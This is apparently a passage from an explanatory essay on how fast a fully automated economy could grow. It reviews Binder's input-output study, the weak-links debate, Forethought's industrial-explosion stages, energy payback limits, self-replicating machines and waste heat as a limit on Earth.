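Binder uses the US government's tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, with 398 products. Other official figures show what equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that private firms depend on, which brings the total value to about $34 trillion. Using tables for other rich countries gives similar growth rates.

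Binder's calculation assumes full automation but no other new technology. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that in standard growth models, new ideas would make an automated economy accelerate, but Binder leaves that effect out. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it works nearly around the clock. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

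The table adds one complication at a time. The entries are growth rates per year.

| Included so far | Plants as busy as now | Plants staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice the capital needed for mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
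| Household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

In the main case, output grows at a rate of 0.59 per year and doubles every 1.2 years. Plants in the middle column run day and night but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. Without stops, the rate is 0.95 and output doubles in nine months. Binder expects a robot economy to grow at a rate between these two. Forethought separately estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current technology. In a sequel to the study, Binder lets producers change their methods, which raises the maximum rate to between 1 and 2 per year.

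Consumption makes the largest difference. If people consume part of the output, growth in the main case falls to 0.32 per year, which means doubling every 2.2 years. The economy therefore doubles roughly every year only if the owners reinvest almost everything or the plants hardly ever stop.

The result is also sensitive to the price of robots and computing. In the study, a tenfold increase lowers the middle column's second entry from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. Growth is still extremely fast, but the reduction is large, whereas Binder wrote in a later article that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

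### Poorer ores and the end of cheap oil

Miners dig up the best deposits first. Copper ores mined around 1900 were about 2% copper, and the average today is about 0.5%. Halving the grade doubles the rock a mine has to dig and crush for each ton of copper, so it roughly doubles the equipment needed too.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use. A second economy the size of today's would therefore need about 800 million tons more. Binder estimates that the grade of the worst ore in use would fall to 0.37%, which would raise the equipment needed per ton by about a third. For an economy ten times today's size, the grade would fall to about 0.15% and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per ton.

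Smooth extrapolation probably fails soon after that. Below a concentration of about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort out. The atoms are spread through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But manufacturers can replace most copper wiring with aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

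A fast-growing economy is mostly steel and concrete, so iron matters more than copper, and iron ore is plentiful. Binder calculates that poorer ores of all the metals combined would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, the rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

Fuel is the bigger problem. If oil and gas needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall to 0.41 per year. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and an economy that doubled twice would use up most of the rest. Running everything on electricity avoids this, but power plants that don't burn fuel need more equipment up front. At costs projected for 2030, the growth rate is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, before accounting for delays or consumption. The delays in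 the main case would lower the solar figure to about 0.40, a doubling time of 21 months.

The solar figure is probably optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage. One reader of the study pointed out that this is far too little to keep factories running through cloudy weeks. Binder agreed, and noted that batteries can be expensive.

### How delays slow growth

People often object that an economy can't double every year if its factories take a year or two to build. A model with one industry is enough to check this. Suppose each unit of capital produces k new units a year, and each new unit takes T years to start working. The capital that starts work today is what the economy produced T years ago, when it was smaller. If the economy grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), so

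g = k·e^(−gT)

g is on both sides of the equation, but we can find it quickly by trial and error. Suppose k = 1 and the delay is half a year. If g were 0.8, the right side would be e^(−0.4), or 0.67, which is less than g. If g were 0.6, the right side would be 0.74, which is more than g. The two sides agree at g = 0.70.

| Delay T, years | Growth rate g, with k = 1 | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
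| 0 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 20 |

If factories take two years to build, the economy doubles in 20 months, before a factory started at the beginning of that period is finished. This is possible because builders are always starting more factories than they are finishing.

Delays reduce growth more when growth is fast. If k is 4 instead of 1 and the delay is still half a year, g is only 1.7, so quadrupling productivity multiplies the growth rate by 2.4.

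Binder assumes delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Equipment and buildings each make up about half of the capital, so the average delay is about 0.29 years. Putting this delay and k = 0.70 into the equation gives 0.59, the same as the full calculation with 398 products.

A six-month average delay corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Builders add materials throughout construction, so the foundations sit unused for the whole period and the last machines for almost none of it, which makes the average delay about half the construction time. Most factories take one to two years to build, and Tesla's Shanghai plant took about a year from groundbreaking to regular operation. Even with a two-year delay for buildings, which means four years of construction, growth before the allowance for mining would still be 0.48.

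### Starting from today's economy

The two-industry example also shows why growth starts slowly. Suppose households keep using $20 billion of electricity a year, and all new machines go wherever they add most to growth. Each extra dollar of machine output requires 50 cents of machines in the factory and a dollar's worth in the power plant that supplies it. At first, only $3 billion of new machines a year are available for expansion. That surplus grows at 0.5 per year, but machine output takes 3.6 years to double for the first time, and electricity takes 6.5. Electricity's second doubling takes only 2.1 years and its third takes 1.7, close to the 1.4-year doubling time at the fastest possible growth rate.

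Electricity output doubles slowly because it starts out large. Machine makers use only a fifth of it, so their use must grow sixfold before total output doubles.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same calculation for the United States, using 71 industries and holding household consumption at today's level. Machinery and basic metals double in months, because the country now makes so little of them that a modest share of its other output is enough to expand them. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, because they are already a big industry and today's power system needs more than seven dollars of equipment for every dollar of yearly sales.

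Without delays, utility output doubles in 2.4 years if plants run around the clock and in 4.3 years if they run only as much as they do now. If plants run around the clock, delays and saving change the doubling time as follows.

| Share of output invested | Average delay | Years to first doubling | Years to second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Up to 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
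| Up to 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| Up to 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Up to 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. In the second row, the next doubling takes 2.3 years, about half as long. Investing more than about 70% of output hardly speeds up growth, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save at most a few months, because most of the roughly $50 trillion worth that Americans own is either housing or still in use.

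In the calculation, a planner decides what every industry should build. Over a long enough period, the planner's final goal has little effect on most of the plan. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway. Local roads are fine for a short trip, but on a long one it is quicker to take the motorway, even if it is out of the way, and leave it near the destination. Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 15 years should first expand machinery, metals and construction together at the maximum rate, and build the shoe factories only near the end.

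A real economy has no such planner. Investors would need time to notice the opportunity and would put some money into the wrong industries. But the economy will probably have shifted towards machines and power plants before AGI arrives, as spending on data centres already shows. Binder leaves out both effects because nobody can estimate them well.

For a scenario with dates, the slow start matters more than the final growth rate. If electricity doubled every year from the first day of full automation, there would be about 20 times as much after 4.3 years, but in Binder's calculation it only doubles in that time. A scenario can have an economy that eventually doubles every year or so, but it should allow four or five years for the first doubling and a couple more for the second.

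### Whether people are still needed

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that a few tasks that machines can't do, which they call weak links, will hold back all the others. In their model, σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, producers need every task in fixed proportions. They use 0.3, which is fairly close to zero.

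Suppose machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. If the remaining tasks account for a share u of costs, output is multiplied by

(1/u)^(σ/(1−σ))

Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third of the economy, so u is two-thirds. With σ = 0.3, infinitely good AI would raise output by less than 20%. If machines did all but 5% of the work, output would rise 3.6-fold.

Binder is much more optimistic about nearly the same case. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 tasks can move to the remaining one.

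The two figures come from different assumptions about the workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps the number of people in the remaining tasks fixed. If everyone else moved into those tasks, their model would give a further 20-fold increase on top of the 3.6-fold one. With σ at zero, the 3.6 falls to 1, leaving Binder's 20-fold increase. Binder's reply therefore holds even under strict weak links, as long as the workers can move and learn the new jobs.

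The limit on growth also depends on what the 5% is a share of. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in American business in 2023, so people did 19%. They got the estimate by asking ChatGPT to research lists of tasks, and describe it as a "heroic measurement". If the tasks that nobody can automate are 5% of all tasks, they are about a quarter of what people do now. With fixed proportions, moving everyone into those tasks would allow less than fourfold growth, or just under two doublings. If they are 5% of what people do now, the limit is a little over four doublings, which would take around a decade from today's economy.

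The most convincing examples of weak links don't affect factories much. Jones and Tonetti mention looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. An economy can build machines without the first three. Rewiring is more relevant, as is any repair job where every case is different.

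Binder's result depends on robots as well as AI that can do office work. Binder thinks the robots would follow quickly, because control has been the missing part. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook in place of a hand. These examples are good evidence that crude hands can do a lot of skilled work, but weaker evidence that millions of cheap robots will keep working without constant repairs.

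Jones and Tonetti forecast much slower growth than Binder. In one simulation, automation continues at its historical pace and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, all machines improve as fast as computers have, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts growth at 13% a year by 2040. These simulations estimate how gradually automation will happen, whereas Binder assumes it has already happened. When machines can do every task, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model explodes too.

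Critics of the model therefore mostly dispute its timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in the same general way, whereas real companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour, and expects general-purpose robots around the end of this decade. That date may well be too early, but the argument about σ is correct.

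Binder accepts that the result is conditional. On this view, economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology. The calculation doesn't give a probability. A person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made the same criticism, that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

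### Whether averages hide a bottleneck

Even 398 products is a coarse breakdown of a whole economy, and the equipment data are coarser. The government reports equipment holdings for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder has to assume that every industry in a group needs the same amount of equipment per dollar of output.

Averaging industries together can lower the estimated growth rate. With 71 industries instead of 398, the rate for round-the-clock running falls from 0.79 to 0.71. A detailed table lets the calculation expand only the most useful part of a group, such as machine tools, while a coarse one forces the whole group to grow together. For the same reason, Binder thinks the rates for other rich countries, which come from tables with only 45 industries, are probably too low.

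Averages can still hide a scarce product. Dysprosium, for example, makes up 2–4% of the magnets in motors that run hot. It occurs in small, fixed proportions with other rare metals, so miners who wanted much more of it might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in metals that nobody needs. Binder's analysis of mining would put dysprosium in the same category as iron, gold and silver, which would hide its scarcity.

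If the problem is only cost, this hardly matters. Binder finds that the whole category could need 20 times as much equipment and the economy would still grow at 0.64 per year. A product whose output can't expand quickly at any price is a much more serious problem. If every robot needed a part whose production could grow by no more than 0.3 per year, and nobody found a substitute, the number of robots would eventually grow no faster than that. ASML's lithography machines are the best-known candidate for such a bottleneck. Tables denominated in dollars can't rule one out, so the calculation is good evidence that ordinary costs won't prevent fast growth, but much weaker evidence that a single supplier won't.

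### Whether owners would reinvest

To estimate how much people would consume if investment paid far better than it does now, Binder uses a standard rule from the economist Frank Ramsey:

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the growth rate if everything is reinvested, ρ is how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption a year later, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. The last row of Binder's results corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.1 and an η of roughly 1.5. In the main case, r is 0.59 and the actual growth rate g is about 0.32, so people reinvest a little over half of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment. The same rule would lower the solar economy's growth rate from 0.40 to 0.20, a doubling time of three and a half years.

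Binder thinks real owners would save more than this because they compete. If two countries start out equal, and one reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8 while the other reinvests half, the first is more than twice as large after two years. Governments that fear each other would find that gap hard to ignore. High investment is also plausible, since China has invested more than 40% of its output for most of the past two decades.

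A few determined investors might be enough. In a simpler model, Binder has them build a separate automated sector that reinvests all of its own output. If they start by investing 13% of GDP each year, about what Americans now spend on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The smaller investment adds only about seven years because the sector grows mostly from its own output.

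Investors would still have to believe in this growth. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, presents a model in which AI shifts income to owners who save a lot, which lowers interest rates and can sustain high investment. But the same economy can also stay at a low level of capital, and moving to the high level takes a period of unusually optimistic share prices. Binder's model doesn't have this problem because a planner chooses how much to invest.

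One reader of the study asked who would want all this output, since nobody buys a car every other day. The objection is weak for the first few doublings, because most people in the world are far poorer than a wealthy American. After that, continued doubling needs some other purpose, and people who replied to the reader suggested arms races and huge projects to remake the world. These are possible, but they aren't what most people imagine when they read that the economy will keep doubling.

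### Physical output and GDP

Binder measures physical output and does not try to convert it into GDP. GDP counts goods at the prices people pay for them, so each machine adds less to GDP when machines become much cheaper.

Statisticians calculate GDP growth roughly by multiplying each product's growth by its share of spending and adding up the results. If manufactured goods are half of spending and their output doubles in a year while services stay the same, GDP grows by about 50%. If goods later become so cheap that they make up a tenth of spending, another doubling adds only 10%. This has already happened with computers. Jones notes that a phone now contains over 100 million times as many transistors as a comparable device could in the early 1970s, yet computing's share of the American economy has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985.

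GDP growth and growth in physical output could be closer during a rapid build-out, because investors would be spending most of the economy's income on machines and factories. But *AI 2040* forecasts 85% GDP growth, which is a different claim from a doubling of physical output, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Neither measure shows how well people live. In Binder's calculation, the fastest way to double electricity takes 2.4 years, and households consume no more at the end than at the start.

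## Output that doubles in months or weeks

An economy that doubled every year with the methods of 2017 would presumably soon replace them. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect the number of robots and other machines that do physical work to double about once a year at first. They think each doubling would then take less time as robots got easier to make, eventually only weeks or even days. They call this process the industrial explosion and divide it into three stages.

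In the first, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output could double by bringing ordinary manual workers closer to the level of the best, triple by running firms better, and up to double again by moving office workers into manual jobs. Together, these would raise physical output about tenfold, but only once. The threefold estimate for better-run firms looks too high. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between average and top factories, which would raise output per unit of input by a little over 10%.

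In the second stage, factories run without people, and robots build more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of products. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, in which Davidson argues for weekly doubling, calls this stage "atomically precise manufacturing".

### A year at first, then less

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. The method they trust more compares the value a factory adds each year with the cost of its buildings and equipment. With this method, they get a doubling time of a year or less after allowing for better management by AI.

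The other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and as skillfully as the best people, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost includes only a small charge for the factory, because the owner spreads the expense over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, the factory has to pay for itself in about one year, so the charge is ten times as high. Building factories quickly also costs extra. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, and replacing human engineers and managers with AI shortens it to about one year. Binder's input-output tables give a similar figure by a very different method, which lends the estimate some support.

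The acceleration comes from learning curves. In most of the industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halved after production doubled between one and five times, and for the whole economy it took about three doublings. They assume that halving the cost of robots doubles the growth rate. If costs halve every three doublings, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take half a year each, and so on. The doubling time would reach about a week after 17 or 18 doublings, a little under six years from the start.

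The supply of energy eventually stops the doubling. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and needed 100 watts each, like a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids that manufacturers had built when Davidson and Hadshar made their estimate. Over that billionfold increase, a slow learning curve cuts the doubling time from a year to a few days, an average one to a few hours, and the fastest to less than a second. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, which is a good reason not to extend any of these curves so far.

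The billionfold expansion also applies only to humanoids, which start from almost nothing. The mines, power plants and factories that robots need already exist on a large scale. Davidson and Hadshar concede that such equipment might have a worse learning curve, but its starting size matters too. People already use about 20 terawatts (TW) of power, and 5% of sunlight is 10,000 TW, so the rest of the industrial system can grow about 500-fold, which is nine doublings instead of thirty. If costs halve with every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to six or seven weeks, but if they halve with every five, it falls only to about three and a half months.

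One reader suggested that superintelligence would learn more from each doubling than people do. That is plausible, but if it's true, we can't use past learning curves to predict how fast output would grow.

### Four to eight months with known methods

The third part of Binder's study estimates how fast an automated economy could grow with methods that companies use now or used in the past, without relying on learning curves. The result is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The estimate assumes that permits take no time and that construction matches the fastest pace on record.

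| Methods | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 |
| Without offices and other things that serve workers | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| The same, plus older recipes for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 |
| Without offices, plus better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| Without offices, plus better management, shorter-lived equipment and older recipes for 97 products | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 |

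The first saving is that a mine that uses only robots doesn't need an office block, a payroll department, staff lunches or trucks with driver's cabs.

Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine produces nearly all of its output when it is a negligible part of the economy, so a cheaper one that lasts a few years is a better investment.

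Older recipes help because American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machines. That made sense when labour was expensive, but it raised the amount of equipment needed per ton of product. By Binder's calculation, the maximum growth rate of the American economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, so a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could become more economical than one with five workers and a lot of machinery. For each of 97 products, Binder picks the cheapest recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Each choice has to include the whole recipe, so a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with construction methods and law firms from 1972.

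The evidence is strongest for removing offices, because this step mostly involves sorting official records by whether the items serve workers or production. Binder is most confident about this step, although the share of legal and consulting work that would disappear is a guess. The evidence is also fairly solid for using older recipes for goods that people can compare by the ton or kilowatt-hour, such as aluminium and electricity, since real plants used those recipes at scale. Together, these two changes give a doubling time of about seven and a half months.

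The evidence for shorter-lived equipment is much weaker. Binder's limits on how far each kind of equipment could shrink came from the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them. A doubling time of seven or eight months is therefore easier to believe than one of four months.

Both ends of the range assume that owners reinvest everything. Under the consumption rule Binder used for the yearly doubling, a doubling time of four to eight months becomes roughly seven to fourteen months.

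### How energy payback caps growth

Going much faster requires new technology, and Binder begins with energy, because every other industry uses it. The energy payback time of a power system is how long the system takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if everything else were free and all the power went into making more panels, each panel could make only a tenth of a new one per day. So

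g ≤ 1 / payback time

and the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.693 times the payback time, or about seven days for this panel.

The input-output tables give a payback time for each industry, including what its suppliers use. In an economy that runs on electricity from today's kind of solar farm, the power industry's payback time is about 1.6 years. That caps growth at 0.64 per year, a doubling time of 13 months. The whole economy grows at only 0.48 per year because it must also build other things. No other industry in the tables has a payback time as long as solar power's. It is about four weeks for machine tools, less than three weeks for steel, and about a month for the present power industry, which mostly burns fuel.

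Engineers could shorten the payback time by making materials with less energy or by using less material. The first option is limited because separating iron from the oxygen in its ore, for example, takes a minimum amount of energy that no technology can avoid. This minimum, called the Gibbs free energy, is between a few MJ and a few tens of MJ per kilogram for most materials. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. Copper is an exception, since most of the energy used to produce it goes into digging and crushing rock.

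### A power system built to last one year

Using less material helps far more. Today's solar panels last about 25 years, and most of their weight protects them for that long. In the fourth part of the study, Binder designs a power system that only has to last one year, which is plenty if the system doubles every few weeks.

The solar panel is reduced to a plastic film, without the heavy glass and metal frame. The film weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. Machines roll it out over the ground like farmers' plastic sheeting and staple it down. The two layers that absorb light are each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of film takes about 4 MJ to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it generates the energy needed to make the film alone in little more than a day.

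Most of the energy goes into delivering the power. The figures below are for a system with overnight storage that sends electricity 1,000 km.

| Part | Energy to make, MJ per watt delivered | Contribution to payback time, days |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The total is 4.3 days for factories right next to the panels and 28 days for factories 3,000 km away. If manufacturers could make every material with the minimum possible energy, the 10.4 days would fall to 3.4.

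The batteries turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the electricity used to charge them, compared with 85–90% for lithium batteries. But the ore is almost free, and lithium batteries need roughly ten times as much material to store the same amount of electricity.

Some of these parts are not yet in mass production. The light-absorbing layers are perovskites, a family of crystals. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but Binder's design needs about 25% from complete panels that survive a year outdoors. The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours, though a simpler catalyst would lower the efficiency only to about 50%.

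Binder allows for decades of engineering progress, so a scenario with dates can't simply have this system ready when AGI arrives. AI might shorten those decades greatly, but testing whether a panel survives a year outdoors takes a year, unless engineers trust a harsher, faster test.

### Adding the factories and the delays

If building factories took no energy, a payback time of 10.4 days would allow the power supply to double in about a week. Binder gives the example of the cell that smelts aluminium for the power lines. Building the cell takes 2.6 million MJ, and making a year's worth of aluminium in it takes 62 million MJ. Spread over a year of output, building the cell adds only about 4% to the energy needed to make the metal. But if the system doubles every 13 days, the average cell is less than 19 days old, so the construction energy has to be spread over 19 days of output, which adds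 more than 80%.

Adding up 36 processes of this kind gives

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The 154g is the extra payback time due to factories. It rises with g because faster growth leaves less time to recover the cost of each factory. The solution is 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays lengthen this to 16 days. Processing the materials takes only a few days on average, including the wait until morning for panels that crews finish at sunset. Binder estimates that most plants take two to three weeks to build. An aluminium cell takes five weeks because its lining would crack if heated too fast.

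Those build times are also Claude's estimates, and they are much shorter than the three to six months that robot crews might need to build a factory. If every plant took three to six months, the same equation would give a doubling time of roughly three and a half to five weeks. Binder also tried factories that need as much equipment as today's, and the doubling time came to 32 days before any delays. With those factories and six months of construction, it would be around two months. Most of the speed comes from the thin panels, so if they work, it seems fairly safe to say that the power supply could double in two weeks to two months.

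### Caesium, iodine, tin and copper

Materials would not slow the first few doublings. The table shows the amounts needed for 18 TW, about as much power as the world uses now. Reserves are deposits that miners could profitably extract at today's prices.

| Element | Needed for 18 TW, million tons | Reserves, million tons | Reserves run out at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
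| Iodine | 1.6 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 6 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 16 | 980 | 1,100 TW |

Only the perovskite contains caesium, and Binder thinks versions without it should be possible. Seawater contains thousands of times more iodine than the reserves, but it would cost more. Copper could become scarce earlier than Binder suggests. Known resources of 1,500 million tons, which include deposits too poor to mine today, are enough for only 1,700 TW. Panels with that output would cover less than a third of the land, while Binder writes that copper would run short only once they cover most of it. Aluminium could again replace much of the copper.

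The rate of mining is a more immediate problem than the reserves. Mines produce roughly 30,000 tons of iodine a year, so the first 18 TW would need about fifty years of present output. The system also wears out after a year. Rebuilding it takes only 3% of the energy it produces, but without recycling, an 18 TW system would use about two-thirds of the copper the world now mines each year.

Growth this fast also can't last long. Starting from 18 TW and doubling every 16 days, the system would use up caesium reserves in four weeks and copper reserves in about three months. After four and a half months, panels would cover all the land on Earth, even if waste heat were not a problem.

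### What the energy limit leaves out

The sixteen-day limit applies to growth in the energy supply, and the rest of the economy could easily grow more slowly. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but vehicles, robots and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and nobody has worked out a minimal design for those.

In the tables, an economy that runs on fossil fuels, with Binder's other assumptions for known methods, can grow at 1.15 per year. If energy were free, that rate would rise only to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months. Redesigning the power supply alone would therefore still leave an economy that takes months to double.

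Chip output, for example, might be hard to double every 16 days, because processing a wafer takes three months, or between five and six doublings. Chipmakers would have to start nearly 50 wafers for every one they finished. If AI cut the processing time to one month, they would have to start fewer than four, which is manageable. But the number of fabs and lithography machines would also have to double every 16 days.

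### Flies, algae and smaller machines

Davidson and Hadshar also base their figure of "days or weeks" on biology. They look at animals with brains, because a machine that rebuilds an economy has to do complicated things. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

They originally described this as an upper bound on speed. A reader pointed out that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, and that nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as the limit for a machine. Davidson agreed that the term was wrong. Machines might double faster than flies, or they might need to be slower because, unlike flies, they would have to make the machines that make everything else.

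Another reader proposed using the flies themselves. If a thousand one-milligram flies doubled in number every two days, after 100 days they would weigh as much as 10 billion robots of 100 kg each. AI-designed DNA would then let them merge into large "biorobots" through something like metamorphosis. Davidson replied that metamorphosis changes one organism and doesn't join millions together, that larger organisms generally reproduce more slowly, and that it is unclear how the flies would take instructions.

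The flies would also need food. Even if they turned every kilogram of food into a kilogram of fly, they would eat about a third of the world's annual grain harvest, half of it in the last two days. Flies can double quickly because plants have already spent months collecting the energy in that food.

Algae are a better comparison, because they collect their own energy. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes them as "solar-powered, self-replicating factories" that can double in less than a day, and the fastest need only a couple of hours. They prove that a solar-powered system can quickly collect as much energy as it took to build. But algae can't generate electricity, build large rigid structures or send energy over long distances. Their doubling time therefore leaves out power lines and batteries, which account for most of Binder's 10.4 days.

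Small size is the other reason that algae are fast. If a machine is a tenth as long and its arms move at the same speed, each movement covers a tenth of the distance and takes a tenth of the time. Mass depends on the cube of length, so copying time should rise with the cube root of mass. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, compared 126 species and nine artificial systems, some of which existed only on paper, and found a slightly weaker relationship:

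t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is the copying time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. On this line, a machine that copies itself in a year weighs about 10 kg, and one that does so in a week weighs about a milligram.

The line may not apply to machines. Nearly all the data come from living things, and Freitas and Merkle note that copying time also depends on how many parts a machine has and how much of the copy it makes from raw materials. Some 3D printers weighing 200–500 kg can produce the equivalent of a copy in one to three months, about ten times faster than the line predicts, but they don't make their own motors or chips.

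*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an engineer's proposal, applies the idea at a more practical size. It would shrink a machine shop to a fifth of its length, reducing its mass from 6,250 kg to 50 kg, and replace the machinist with a robot. It estimates a doubling time of about five weeks, and the small machines would build larger ones once there were enough of them. The engineer notes that some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't speed up when it shrinks. A reader added that a machine shop cuts metal but doesn't make it, so a complete system would also need a steel mill, furnace linings, protective coatings and wire-drawing equipment.

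Molecular manufacturing would be hard to start. Freitas and Merkle expect the first molecular assembler to be a large device that puts tiny parts together one at a time, which would be very slow. Production would speed up only after such devices had built small assemblers. Some of Forethought's readers think superintelligence would reach that point so quickly that it would make little use of ordinary robots, and Davidson accepts that it might skip the robot stage.

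Even then, tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would need batteries and power lines, which are subject to the same physical limits, so Binder expects their energy supply to double in weeks as well. It could double in a few days only if the machines did all their work beside their own solar panels.

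## Heat as a limit on Earth and in orbit

Solar panels would cover all of Earth's land after eight or nine doublings of today's energy use. Nuclear or fusion power would need far less land, but heat would limit its growth a little sooner than land would limit solar, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A processor turns all its electricity into heat. A car's engine heats the air directly, and friction turns the car's motion into heat too. The exceptions are small, such as light that escapes into space and energy stored in refined metals until they corrode.

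Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating infrared light into space. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a warm surface radiates:

P = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is a number between 0 and 1, about 0.9 for most painted surfaces. If people release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that heat too.

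### How many doublings Earth can take

People use 20 TW of power, which comes to 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over Earth's 510 million square kilometres. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added. Waste heat therefore hardly affects the global climate today.

A hundredfold rise in human energy use would bring its waste heat to 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has about the same effect, and would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings, which is about 230 years at 2% growth a year, or less than seven years at one doubling a year.

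Balbi and Lingam calculate warming from the energy balance alone. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has an average surface temperature of 288 K, so Q extra watts per square metre raise the temperature by

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

| Energy use | Added heat, W/m² | Warming by this formula | Doublings | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×100 | 4 | 1.2 °C | 6.6 | 230 |
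| ×520 | 20 | 6 °C, enough in some models for a global collapse of biodiversity | 9.0 | 320 |
| ×4,400 | 170 | 42 °C, at which Earth could start losing its water to space | 12.1 | 420 |

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, so the first row shows 1.2 °C instead of 3 °C. With feedbacks, 6 °C of warming would need only seven or eight doublings.

The oceans also take decades to warm, so if energy use doubled every year, the surface would probably have warmed by little more than half a degree when heat output reached a hundred times today's level. People might not yet take the problem seriously, and the rest of the warming would follow even if growth stopped that day.

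The heat would affect some places much earlier. Energy use in the contiguous United States already averages about 0.4 watts per square metre, ten times the world average, and dense cities release far more.

### Heat from different sources of power

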